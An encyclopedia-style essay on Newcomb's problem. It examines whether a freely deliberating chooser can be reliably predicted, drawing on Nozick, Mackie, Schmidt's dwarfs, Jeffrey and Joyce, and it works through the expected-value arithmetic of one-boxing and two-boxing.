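# Newcomb's Problem: Can a Free Chooser Be Reliably Predicted?

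## Newcomb's problem and the freedom of the chooser

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a person ought to choose when the outcome is uncertain. A predictor who is nearly always right forecasts what someone will choose and sets out the prizes accordingly, before that person chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have mostly used it to compare theories of rational choice, but it also raises questions about freedom. One is whether anyone can forecast a choice that reliably when the chooser has time to think and may change their mind. Another is what would be left for the chooser to decide if someone could.

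There are two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the choice, a predictor studies the chooser, then puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. The chooser then decides, knowing these rules but not the forecast. In the version Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 magazine column devoted to Nozick's comments, the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who measures brain states to test a theory of human psychology.

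| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, adds a condition that shorter versions of the problem omit. After the predictor has filled the boxes, the chooser has ample time to think, with pencil and paper if needed, and is free to reconsider any earlier view and reach a different conclusion. The timing matters because thinking done before the forecast could influence it. Neal therefore rejects a predictor who reads the decision from the chooser's brain less than half a second before the choice, since that would leave no time to reconsider.

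### The two arguments

The case for two-boxing depends on the money already being in place. If the closed box is full, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both brings $1,000 and taking one brings nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more either way, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world. The philosopher David Lewis (1981) argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that choosers have no control over whether the million is there and can only take or leave the thousand.

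The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's accuracy. Anyone who takes one box has good reason to think that the predictor foresaw this and put the million in. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right, and let it be the same for both choices. The expected winnings are then:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000*p*
- two-boxing: 1,001,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*, which simplifies to 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000

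One-boxing has the higher expectation when 1,000,000*p* exceeds 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000, where *p* is the probability that the predictor is right. Collecting terms gives 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, so *p* must exceed 0.5005. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) uses a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time. At that accuracy, the expectation is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

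The threshold depends on the prizes. If the closed box could hold only ten times what the open box holds, the threshold would rise to 0.55. The calculation also assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the chooser as the last. Even so, a predictor barely better than a coin is enough for the two arguments to support different choices. Nozick presumed that with an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes, but Neal thinks many people would still take only one. If Neal is right, a predictor who is right six times in ten is enough to raise the puzzle about rational choice, though it would not make most people doubt their freedom. The worry about free will arises with the much higher accuracy that Nozick had in mind.

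Arithmetic can't settle the disagreement, which Schmidtz and Wright trace to two ways of sorting the same four payoffs. If the payoffs are sorted by what the predictor forecast, as in the table above, two-boxing wins in both columns. If they are sorted by whether the forecast was correct, neither choice dominates. One-boxing pays $999,000 more if the predictor was right and $1,001,000 less if the predictor was wrong. A natural rule would be to trust dominance only when the probabilities of the states do not vary with the act, which would rule out dominance here.

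Nozick considered that rule and rejected it because of a case like this. A man knows that his father was either S, who died of an inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, or T, who did not carry it. The gene for the disease also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because an academic career would be a sign of the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's career is evidence about who his father was but cannot change it. In the same comments in Gardner's column, Nozick warned that a clear case does not by itself decide an unclear one, because whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder might also change the answer.

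### Two decision theories

Each argument has grown into a general theory. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should do what gives the best expected outcome, using probabilities conditional on the act. Causal decision theory is the view that one should do what can be expected to cause the best outcome. The formulas below follow Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays. *A* is an act, the *S*'s are states of the world that the act does not influence, Pr is the chooser's probability and V is value:

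- evidential: choose the *A* with the highest Σ Pr(*S* | *A*) × V(*S* and *A*)
- causal: choose the *A* with the highest Σ Pr(*S*) × V(*S* and *A*)

The formulas differ only in whether the probability of the state is conditional on the act. In Newcomb's problem, the states are the two possible forecasts. On the evidential formula, the probability of a full box is *p* for a one-boxer and 1 − *p* for a two-boxer, which gives the sums already worked out. On the causal formula, it is a single number, *q*, whichever act the chooser considers. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth 1,000 more for every *q*. Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) draws the same contrast in statistical terms. The evidential quantity, E(*U* | *A* = *a*), is the average utility among people who in fact do *a*, and the causal quantity,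 E(*U*(*a*)), is the average utility there would be if an outside intervention made people do *a*.

Whether a free choice is predictable can change what evidential decision theory recommends, but not what causal decision theory recommends. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes either way, and predictability affects only how much money she should expect to find. As Gallow points out, an evidential decision theorist would also take both boxes if she had a way of choosing that the predictor could not foresee.

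### Nozick's stipulations

Three of Nozick's conditions bear directly on freedom. One is that the predictor is almost certainly right. The chooser believes this because of the predictor's record, which covers the chooser's own past choices in other situations and many other people's choices in this one. Many of those people presumably deliberated too. The condition therefore requires deliberation to be predictable, and anyone who doubts that it is doubts the set-up itself, as some early readers did. Of the first 148 letters to Gardner's magazine from readers trying to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, but 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four more argued that such a predictor could not exist without contradiction.

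Another condition is that the choice does not cause the prediction. Nozick set aside backward causation, so something else must link the two. The usual account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats as uncontentious, is that some earlier condition of the chooser caused both the choice and, through the predictor's examination, the prediction. This common cause gives rise to the worry about freedom. The prediction does not influence the choice, since the chooser never sees it. If anything constrains the choice, it is the earlier condition, which would have been present even without a predictor.

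Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the chooser to randomise, say by tossing a coin. Otherwise a chooser could easily escape prediction in a way that had little to do with freedom, because a person who obeys a coin has given up making the decision. Under this rule, the predictor needs to foresee only that the chooser will toss a coin, and the chooser can then expect to win at most $1,000.

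Neal finds the clause unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. But Neal's own example shows how randomising changes the problem. Suppose that half of all choosers one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly but cannot foresee any individual result. By forecasting the more likely act for each group, the predictor is right 80 percent of the time, among one-boxers and two-boxers alike. A chooser who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the forecast was one-boxing, so the predictor is certain to be right if the randomising device selects one box and wrong if it selects two. This chooser can therefore no longer use the public record of 80 percent to judge how either act bears on the forecast.

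### How accurate, and accurate about whom

If the predictor cannot be wrong, two of the four payoffs, $0 and $1,001,000, never occur, and some philosophers conclude that the choice is only between $1,000,000 and $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel denied that certainty changes the character of the problem, because a one-boxer who collects the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Neal leaves out the case of an infallible predictor because it is hard to see how a chooser could be certain of facing one.

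The question of freedom needs separate treatment for reliable and infallible predictors. A merely reliable predictor sometimes errs, so some people end up with nothing or with $1,001,000, and every payoff in the table is possible for choosers in general. That does not show that a particular chooser, whom the predictor got right, could have acted otherwise. If the predictor is infallible, the act is certain to match the forecast. Concluding that the chooser *cannot* do anything else takes further argument, because "cannot" is a stronger claim than "will not".

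"Ninety percent accurate" is ambiguous. The one-boxing argument depends on *conditional accuracy*, meaning how often the predictor is right among those who one-box and, separately, among those who two-box. The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that neither a high overall score nor a high success rate for each kind of forecast guarantees high conditional accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 choosers one-box and 900 two-box, and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 50 of the one-boxers and, by mistake, for five of the two-boxers. The predictor is right 94.5 percent of the time overall, and 50 of its 55 forecasts of one-boxing come true, but a one-boxer has only a 50 percent chance of finding the million.

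When the two accuracies differ, one-boxing has the higher expectation if their sum exceeds 1.001. The crowd just described meets this condition, with a sum of about 1.494 (0.5 plus roughly 0.994). A predictor who forecast two-boxing for everyone would not meet it, however high the overall accuracy, because the sum would be exactly 1.

### Three questions about freedom

People who say that nobody could predict a free choice, or that a predicted choice was not free, may be answering any of three questions.

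Whether an observer can predict the choice depends on what they can learn beforehand, and the answer may well vary with the chooser and the method.

Philosophers disagree about whether choosers can predict their own choices while still making up their minds. Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that people weighing an act have no degree of belief about whether they will perform it. The philosopher James Joyce disagreed. Any difficulty comes from the chooser's own position and doesn't prevent others from predicting the choice, just as a spouse may know what a diner will order before the diner does.

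A perfect record of prediction would not show whether a chooser is still able to take either option when someone has correctly predicted the choice.

Isaac Asimov's letter to Gardner's magazine shows how easily being predictable is confused with being unfree. Asimov, a self-described determinist, would take both boxes as a vote for free will, though he expected the predictor to have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. He thought taking one box would mean accepting slavery for a million dollars. But if being foreseen makes a person a slave, the two-boxer whose choice the predictor foresaw is no freer than the one-boxer.

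In his comments in the same column, Nozick also distinguishes predictability from determinism, the thesis that earlier events together with the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Predictability does not logically require determinism, because a being that could somehow see ahead in time might foresee an uncaused decision. And even if determinism is true, some events might be unpredictable, since the laws might fix them in a way that no step-by-step procedure could compute.

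A choice is *open to reasoning* if it depends on how the chooser weighs the considerations, so that a better argument for another act would have led them to do that instead. A choice is *undetermined* if earlier events leave more than one act possible. Either can occur without the other. If a random event in the brain sent someone's hand towards both boxes, the movement would be undetermined, but reasoning would have played no part in it. Nozick suggested that causes might "go through" reasons, as they would if it were a causal truth about someone that only good arguments convince them. That person's choices would be open to reasoning even if earlier events determined all of them.

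Neal remarks that perfectly rational choosers would all do the same thing, whichever act is the rational one, so predicting their choice would be trivial. Neal also describes choosers as free to reconsider, but "free" here has its ordinary sense, which need not imply that the choice is undetermined. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, by contrast, called the question of what to do idle if prior character determines the choice. How far that threatens the chooser's freedom depends on whether character determines the choice through the chooser's reasoning or regardless of it.

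## Mackie: a choice fixed by character is idle

Nozick's story does not explain how the predictor is right, and what a chooser should do may depend on the explanation. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, went through the possible explanations one at a time. In his version the predictor, whom he calls the seer, has been right about everyone who has played so far. The closed box holds at most $10,000 instead of a million, which makes no difference to the argument. Mackie thought it matters whether the contents of the box depend causally on the choice, and that a merely statistical link is irrelevant.

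For each explanation, Mackie considers whether the choice is open and what it would be reasonable to do. He uses "open" to mean open to reasoning, not free in any wider sense.

| How the predictor succeeds | Is the choice open? | What it is reasonable to do |
|---|---|---|
| The closed box always starts full, and a hidden trapdoor empties it if the chooser takes both | Yes | One-box |
| The choice causes the earlier prediction | Yes | One-box |
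| The predictor learns from each round of a repeated game | Yes | One-box |
| The predictor hypnotises the chooser into the act that fits the box | No | There is nothing to decide |
| The predictor has an infallible psychology, and character fixes the choice | No | There is nothing to decide |
| The same, but the chooser can still shape their character before the prediction | Only beforehand | Become a one-boxer |
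| The chooser can develop a character that reliably fools the predictor | Yes | Look like a one-boxer, then two-box |
| The predictor has been lucky | Yes | Two-box |
| Hypnosis or psychology usually works, but a few choosers can escape it | For those few | Two-box |

With a trapdoor, nobody disputes that one-boxing is sensible. Taking both boxes makes the million disappear, so the dominance argument fails because the contents are not settled before the choice. In a repeated game, taking both boxes today cannot empty today's box, but it leads the predictor to leave the next one empty. Someone who gives up $1,000 to get full boxes in later rounds is making an ordinary investment, though they have no such reason in a round they know is the last.

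Backward causation is stranger, but the right choice would be just as clear. Leslie (1991) notes that there would be no paradox if people knew that taking one box caused the earlier prediction of that act, and that the prediction then led to a full box in the ordinary way. Mackie agreed that one-boxing would then make sense, but he called the idea extravagant and assumed that the chooser's act cannot affect what is already in the box.

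Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, replies that a forecast could depend on the choice without being caused by it. Craig is a philosopher of religion, and his predictor is God. If someone takes one box on Friday, then it was already true on Thursday that they would. The choice makes that proposition true, but an event does not *cause* a description of it to be true, and a God who knows every truth will know this one. Craig advises taking one box, as Nozick had already conceded one should if the predictor sees the future.

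If Craig is right, Mackie's list leaves out a case in which the choice is open and the prediction is guaranteed to match it. But putting money in a box on Thursday is an event, and on Craig's account it happens because of what someone does on Friday. Calling the link between the choice and the truth "semantic" does not explain how the choice makes a difference to where the money is. And Nozick had ruled out a predictor who sees the future, so Craig's proposal at best solves a different problem.

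The cases that threaten freedom are hypnosis and infallible psychology. A hypnotist decides whether to fill the box and then makes the chooser act to match. The chooser would do better to take both boxes, if they could, but the hypnotist prevents this when the box is full. An infallible psychologist predicts the choice without interfering, by reading the chooser's character, which already fixes what they will do. Mackie concludes that in both cases something else has settled the choice, so no strategist's recommendation can settle it and any proposed solution is moot.

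If the predictor has just been lucky, the record is no evidence of what the present forecast is, and taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000. Mackie gives the same advice when the predictor has a real method that a few people can escape. But a hypnotist who has put the million in the box has also steered the chooser towards taking only that box, so taking both is hardest when the million is there.

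### The argument in steps

Mackie's argument from these cases goes roughly as follows:

1. Either the choice affects what is in the closed box, or something earlier fixes the choice, or the predictor's past success gives no assurance about this play.
2. If the choice affects the contents, the chooser should take one box.
3. If something earlier fixes the choice, it is idle to ask what to choose.
4. If past success gives no assurance about this play, the chooser should take both boxes.
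5. Newcomb's problem, as Nozick intended it, needs a choice that is open, that does not affect the contents, and that the predictor has nevertheless almost certainly foreseen.
6. None of the possibilities supplies all of this.

Mackie therefore concludes that the paradoxical situation "simply cannot occur". Others, including the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey late in his career, have also refused to treat it as a real choice.

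The list in the first step looks complete only if character either fixes a choice or is useless to the predictor. Suppose a person's character makes one-boxing 95 percent likely. The choice is then open, the act does not affect the contents, and the record still gives good, though imperfect, assurance. If a few people can fool the predictor, Mackie advises taking both boxes, because the act cannot change what is there. That may well be correct, but it is one of the two arguments that produced the puzzle, and a one-boxer will answer it with the other. So for a merely reliable predictor, Mackie has taken a side in Newcomb's problem without showing that it can't arise. The charge of impossibility is more serious for a predictor who cannot be wrong, and in that case it depends on the claim that a fixed choice is idle.

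### Choosing a character

If character fixes the choice, someone who wants the million would have done better to ask "What character should I form?" before the predictor's examination than to ask "What should I choose?" at the boxes. If the predictor is an infallible judge of character, the best character to have is a one-boxer's, because forming it on Monday causes both the forecast on Tuesday and the choice on Wednesday. The philosopher Simon Burgess later divided the problem into stages before and after the predictor has gathered its information.

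The two questions can have different answers, and confusing them causes trouble. The causal decision theorists Allan Gibbard and William Harper accepted that two-boxers end up poorer, because a predictor who richly rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, objects that if acting "irrationally" makes people rich, it must be rational. Mackie's distinction supplies an answer. The predictor pays people for what they were like when it examined them, and taking one box afterwards earns nothing more. A chooser who accepts this may regret not having become a one-boxer, but that regret doesn't help them decide what to do now.

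If the predictor can fail to foresee a last-minute change of mind, there is a better plan than becoming a one-boxer. Mackie's ideal player looks likely to take only the closed box, and perhaps sincerely intends to, but has a change of mind at the last minute and takes both, winning $1,001,000. In a repeated game, this player has to turn up each time as a reformed character and then give in to temptation again.

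Mackie needs his qualification "if it were possible". Burgess denies recommending that anyone try to trick the predictor, but Slezak reads Burgess's two-stage account that way and objects that a reliable predictor will anticipate such a switch. A tendency to abandon good intentions under temptation is as much a part of someone's character as the intentions are, and after several rounds it would be the most obvious thing about them. The trick works on a predictor who can detect present intentions but can't tell how long they will last. Such a predictor would do well with people who stick to their intentions and badly with people who waver. So the case of a last-minute change shows that a good record with some kinds of chooser need not extend to others, but not that anyone could fool a predictor who also understood people who waver.

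### Bypassing deliberation and working through it

Hypnosis and character fix a choice in different ways. A hypnotised chooser will take one box even if they go over both arguments and find the case for two boxes overwhelming. The hypnotist has bypassed their deliberation, so for them there is no point in asking which argument is better.

Character usually affects choices through deliberation. Suppose Ana distrusts any reasoning that leaves the people who follow it poorer. The predictor knows this and works out that she will consider the dominance argument, remember that two-boxers tend to leave with $1,000, and take one box. Her character determines her choice, but only by determining which considerations convince her. If the open box had held $2,000,000, she would have taken both boxes, and the predictor would have foreseen that too, whereas the hypnotised chooser would have made the same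 choice as before.

Mackie thought a recommendation could not determine a choice that character had already determined. That is false of Ana, because her character makes her responsive to recommendations. If, after the boxes were in place, a friend gave her an essay defending two-boxing, and it was the kind that would persuade her, she would take both boxes. An infallible predictor would have had to allow for the essay.

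Outside decision theory, people usually accept that thinking can have a point even when someone is certain of its result. A teacher may be quite sure that a careful pupil will work out that 17 times 23 is 391. The pupil still has to do the multiplication. If she put down her pencil because her answer was already certain, she would not arrive at it, and the teacher would have been wrong about her.

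Mackie can grant that Ana's reasoning helps determine her choice and ask how it can benefit her once the box is shut. This is a better reply than insisting that a fixed choice can never be open. The two-boxing argument holds the contents fixed and compares two acts, but if the predictor is infallible, only one of those acts will ever accompany the actual contents. The philosopher Don Locke, whom Craig quotes, went further and held that after an infallible prediction the chooser cannot choose otherwise. Ana could have reasoned her way to a different act only if something about her or her circumstances had been different before the forecast, so by the time she chooses, everything that might have made her a millionaire is in the past.

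This reply counts against using dominance in the limit case, although Howard Sobel, for one, thought dominance still applied there. It does not make Ana's deliberation idle, because the same could be true of any choice in a world where earlier events determine everything. In such a world, a diner is going to order one particular dish, and her tastes were in place before she sat down. Hardly anyone would conclude that she needn't read the menu, and a waiter's ability to foresee her order would not give her a reason to stop. If the diner's deliberation is worthwhile, Ana's can be too, and if determinism does make choosing idle, it does so for every choice, not just the one in Newcomb's problem.

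Mackie could still reply that the diner's reasoning gets her the whole dinner, whereas Ana's decides only whether she gets an extra $1,000, if her choice cannot affect the forecast. Ana's deliberation then matters much less than the size of the prize suggests. But she still has $1,000 to decide about, and on Mackie's own view that what counts is what her choice causes, she should presumably take it.

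Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, also quoted by Craig, accepted that such a predictor would prove free choice an illusion. They added that we must still behave as if free choice existed. Someone who behaves that way still has to choose between one box and two, and will want to know which choice is better.

### Schmidt's dwarfs

Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, set out to refute the claim that the situation cannot occur by describing a universe in which it does. In this classical universe, the positions and motions of the particles at one time determine everything that follows. It contains dwarfs far too small for human microscopes to detect. For decades the dwarfs have recorded the motion of every particle in ordinary matter on Earth, and from these records they can calculate all the chemical and nuclear reactions in a human body for the next 24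 hours. Beyond that, their forecasts are too imprecise to use.

On the morning of their birthday, the player finds two open boxes on the kitchen table. One holds a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty but holds a cheque too small to see, for either £1,000,000 or nothing. A note explains the rules and gives the player one minute to take the £1,000 cheque or leave it to burn. The dwarfs forecast the player's choice and wrote the tiny cheque 24 hours before that minute runs out. Thousands of people have already played, and the dwarfs have been right about all of them.

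The dwarfs can push particles about, but a push takes at least 24 hours and one minute to affect anything human-sized. This delay keeps the story consistent, because the dwarfs can neither upset their own forecast nor reveal it before the player has chosen. If they could reveal it early, a player might do the opposite of what they had written.

Schmidt doesn't claim to have proved that such dwarfs are physically possible. They would have to observe particles accurately enough and calculate quickly enough. They would also have to disturb the particles so little that their forecasts hold for a day, yet enough to set fire to a cheque. Schmidt considers accurate observation the critical requirement and argues that Newtonian mechanics permits it, but nobody had constructed a species of dwarf that met every condition. Physicists also usually interpret quantum mechanics as indeterministic, so such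 beings may be impossible in the actual world. Still, the story does much to show that infallible prediction of a thinking person isn't physical nonsense.

Mackie's objection, however, was about causes, and his list covers the dwarfs' case. The state of the particles a day earlier led to both what the dwarfs wrote and what the player did. On that description, character and circumstances fix the choice, so Mackie would say that asking what to choose is idle.

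Schmidt prefers to say that the choice influences the cheque backwards in time, and that the player should therefore not take the £1,000. To support this, he imagines that tiny robots replace the dwarfs as predictors and kill a dwarf whenever they foresee that a player will take the £1,000. A player who knows this and takes it anyway ends up in court. Schmidt expects people to hold the player responsible for the death, and he thinks we hold people responsible only for what they cause.

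But Schmidt grants that neither matter nor energy travels into the past in this universe, and that a technician who programmed the robots could describe the same events without any backward causation. His case for backward causation rests on which description most people living there would find natural. Slezak objects that such impressions are part of the problem and so cannot solve it, which seems fair. And if Schmidt is right about the causation, the dwarfs' case just belongs in another row of Mackie's list, where the choice affects the contents and one-boxing is sensible. Either way, the dwarfs do not provide the case that Mackie said was impossible.

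Schmidt's trial provides a good case against calling every fixed choice idle. The prosecutor would release a player if somebody else had seized their hand and forced it to the cheque. But the accused thought about both outcomes and chose the money, and the prosecutor argues that determinism does not excuse that. So a cause that bypasses deliberation still differs from one that works through it, even where the particles determine everything. The dwarfs forecast a choice by following the particles involved in the player's thinking, so the forecast could be wrong if the player did not do that thinking.

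The example also answers an argument of Slezak's. He holds that the brain state the predictor relies on must be either the decision itself or something earlier. If it is the decision, it could cause the forecast only by acting backwards in time. If it is something earlier, there is a gap in which the decision might turn out differently. In Schmidt's universe the gap lasts a whole day, but the decision can't turn out differently, because the earlier state of the particles leads to only one later state. A predictor can therefore rely on an earlier state without risking error.

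### Recent arguments that prediction excludes choice

Mackie's conclusion still has defenders. *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), a blog post, advises anyone who thinks they are facing Newcomb's problem to reconsider. The post builds on the work of Terence Horgan, a philosopher who defends one-boxing. On Horgan's account, the chooser knows that the forecast will match the act, or very probably will, without relying on any evidence about which act they will choose.

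According to thiagovscoelho, nobody making a real decision could know that the forecast will match their act. One way to know this is to know both what the predictor forecast and what one will do, but that relies on evidence about the act. The other is to know of a law or mechanism that connects the sources of the forecast with the sources of the act. If the mechanism bypasses deliberation, there is no decision to make. If deliberation still makes a difference, the post argues, a chooser who takes that into account can no longer be sure of a match.

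The last step assumes that deliberation makes a difference only if its result is not yet fixed. Schmidt's universe is a counterexample, because the player's thinking affects what they do even though it has only one possible result. A chooser who understood how the dwarfs worked could be sure that the forecast would match the act without knowing what either would be, just as someone can know that two copies of this morning's newspaper carry the same headline before opening either. The post restates Mackie's choice between a fixed act and an unreliable forecast, and like Mackie it leaves out the possibility that deliberation with a fixed result still affects the act.

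The post also uses the *tickle defence*, which raises a different difficulty. Suppose that smoking does not cause lung disease, and that an inherited predisposition causes both the disease and the wish to smoke. People with the predisposition can notice the wish (the "tickle"), and once they have, smoking gives them no further evidence about their health. If character works through wants that choosers can notice in themselves, they may likewise know everything relevant before they act. Their choice would then be evidence about the box for an onlooker, but not for them.

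Newcomb's problem fits this pattern poorly. One-boxers and two-boxers both want the money, so a chooser learns nothing about the forecast by noticing this desire. They differ in which argument they ultimately find convincing. Someone still undecided may have no way to discover which argument that is except by thinking the problem through, and until then a good predictor knows something about them that they don't.

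Another, blunter argument from online discussion does not need an infallible predictor. It is that an agent is not free with respect to an act if someone can predict that act better than chance, however hard the agent tries to prevent this. Suppose an observer bets $100,000 that they can predict, each day for a month, which side of the bed a person will get out of the next morning, and be right more than 75 percent of the time. If the observer wins, the person had every reason to be unpredictable and failed, so supposedly they were not choosing freely. On this view, asking what to choose in Newcomb's problem is as confused as asking what an already wired circuit should output.

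The bet tests whether a person can keep patterns out of a long series of choices. Someone may be very bad at that and still be able, on any given morning, to get out on the left because there is a cold puddle on the right. Choosers in Newcomb's problem also aren't generally trying to be unpredictable, and a one-boxer hopes that the predictor got it right. Unlike the circuit, whose output no argument will change, Ana might well act differently if she heard a good argument for taking both boxes.

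## Joyce: a free chooser can expect to have been predicted

Richard Jeffrey reached much the same verdict as Mackie, but by asking what people must believe about their own acts to be deciding at all, rather than what causes the choice. He concluded that nobody who believed the whole of Newcomb's story could be making a decision. Joyce developed part of his own account of free choice in reply to Jeffrey.

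In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey ranked acts by the evidential formula, and Newcomb's problem became the standard counterexample to his theory. For years he accepted that the problem was a real decision and that taking both boxes was correct, and he tried to amend his theory to match. In *Decision*, an undated draft chapter, he instead denied that people facing Newcomb's problem have a decision to make. If they don't, the problem can't show that a theory of decision gives bad advice. According to Slezak, Jeffrey took the same position in his 2004 book.

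### Jeffrey's argument

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella may start out 50 percent sure that they will and end up nearly certain. Their probability of getting wet falls as a result, but their probability of getting wet *if they carry the umbrella* stays the same. Jeffrey thinks that when a person faces a decision, changes in the probabilities of the acts change the probabilities of the outcomes, but not the probability of each outcome given each act. He calls this constancy *rigidity*, and he thinks it reveals which things a person takes to be causes.

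Newcomb's chooser has beliefs running in both directions, because the act is good evidence about the box and the contents of the box are good evidence about the act. Let *x* be the probability that the closed box is full given one-boxing, *y* the probability that it is full given two-boxing, and *z* the probability of one-boxing given a full box. There are two ways to write the probability of one-boxing with a full box, *x* × P(one-boxing) and *z* × P(full). Likewise, two-boxing with a full box has the probability *y* × P(two-boxing), which equals (1 − *z*) × P(full). Dividing one equation by the other gives the odds on one-boxing:

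P(one-boxing) / P(two-boxing) = *zy* / ((1 − *z*)*x*)

If *x* is 0.9, *y* is 0.1 and *z* is 0.9, the chooser must be 50 percent sure of taking one box. If *z* is 0.5 instead, they must be 10 percent sure. Deliberation normally ends with one act at a probability close to 1, but a chooser who keeps all three numbers fixed can never reach that point.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the story doesn't supply all three numbers. Nozick says that the forecast will almost certainly be right, which on the usual reading gives *x* and *y*. He does not give *z*, the proportion of people with full boxes who went on to take only one. In an ordinary decision, as Jeffrey points out, nobody needs to know *z*, and it varies with the probability of the act. Jeffrey therefore needs a reason to think that something in the background keeps the probability of the act fixed, and he finds that reason in the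 common cause.

His example is a smoker who believes a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s. On this hypothesis, smoking does not cause lung cancer, but one version of a gene inclines people to both. Jeffrey supplies the figures:

| | Bad version of the gene | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing to smoke | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of cancer | 0.2 | 0.01 |

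The smoker starts out 30 percent sure of having the bad version, which makes continuing 62 percent likely (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5). The probability of cancer is 9.3 percent given continuing and 2.5 percent given quitting, so quitting would be the better news. But if the smoker learned which version they had, their risk of cancer would be the same whether they continued or quit, so they would prefer to continue with either version.

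Jeffrey then asks how far the smoker's probability of continuing can move. Certainty about the gene could only raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5. Nothing the smoker could work out would bring it close to 1 or 0, so neither continuing nor quitting is an option for them. In Jeffrey's words, "you yourself are the chance mechanism". The smoker feels as if they are making up their mind, but they are trying to discover what the gene has already done to it.

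He models Newcomb's problem with an urn. The chooser and the predictor each draw a ticket marked "1" or "2" from the same urn, and the chooser starts with no idea of the mix. The predictor's chance of having drawn a "2" is initially two thirds if the chooser draws a "2" and one third if the chooser draws a "1". The evidential formula favours one-boxing when the gap between these chances is more than 0.001, so at first it favours one-boxing. But as deliberation goes on, the chooser becomes surer of the mix, and their own ticket becomes weaker evidence about the predictor's. On Jeffrey's formulas, the gap after *t* steps is 1/(*t* + 3), so it shrinks to 0.001 at *t* = 997, and after that even the evidential formula favours two-boxing. By then, however, the chooser has learned what was in the urn, which is not the same as having chosen.

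Jeffrey compared Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs back to its own start, where every step looks right but the whole is impossible. He also saw why people resist this conclusion. Anyone who has "quit" smoking several times can believe that they are stuck with a certain chance of continuing. This is much harder to believe about reaching for a box, which the chooser can surely do or not as they please.

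### From decisions to acts

Joyce starts from that difference. In Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, the central claim is that people cannot see themselves as entirely free to do something unless they believe that their decision to do it will cause it. He writes *A* for the act and d*A* for the decision to perform it. Taking one box is an act, and deciding to take one box is something that happens in the chooser's mind beforehand. The condition he calls *efficacy* has two parts:

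- P(*A* | d*A*) = 1
- P(not-*A* | d(not-*A*)) = 1

A chooser has efficacy with respect to an act when they are sure that deciding on it will bring it about and that deciding against it will prevent it. Someone glued to an armchair lacks efficacy with respect to getting up. Jeffrey's smoker also lacks it, since he may decide to quit on Sunday and be smoking again by Thursday. The smoker is a poor model for the person facing the two boxes, who normally has efficacy.

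Suppose the chooser is also sure to decide one way or the other. Then

P(*A*) = P(*A* | d*A*) × P(d*A*) + P(*A* | d(not-*A*)) × P(d(not-*A*)) = P(d*A*),

because the conditional probabilities are 1 and 0. The chooser's confidence that they will take one box is exactly their confidence that they will decide to. Any evidence about the act has to reach them as evidence about the decision.

Joyce explains why it is hard to say what a free chooser may believe about their own decision, in a passage that *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes at length. Someone who changes their mind goes from being certain of one decision to being certain of the opposite one, apparently without learning anything. We would call that irrational if the beliefs were about any other subject.

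### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce's answer draws on the philosopher David Velleman, who noticed that some beliefs help to bring about what they describe. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes 2016) recounts Velleman's version of an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. With a nurse listening, a doctor tells a patient where the nurse is about to take them. The nurse treats the remark as an instruction, so the doctor will be right whichever of several places they name. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*, the freedom to affirm any of several incompatible things without risk of being wrong. The doctor has this freedom even if someone who knew them well could have predicted which place they would name.

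On Velleman's account, people are related to their own acts as the doctor is to the nurse. He supposes that people have a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what they are doing, and that this desire inclines them to do what they expect to do. Fernandes gives the example of Tamsin, who is torn between going to bed and staying up to read. If she comes to believe that she will stay up, this added inclination may be enough to make her do so, and the same holds for going to bed.

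Joyce drops the extra desire. On his view, the belief that matters is about the decision, and forming it is part of deciding. When Ben says "I promise", he makes a promise by saying the words, rather than reporting one he has already made. Similarly, if Tamsin becomes certain, in the course of making up her mind, that she is deciding to go to bed, she cannot be mistaken about it.

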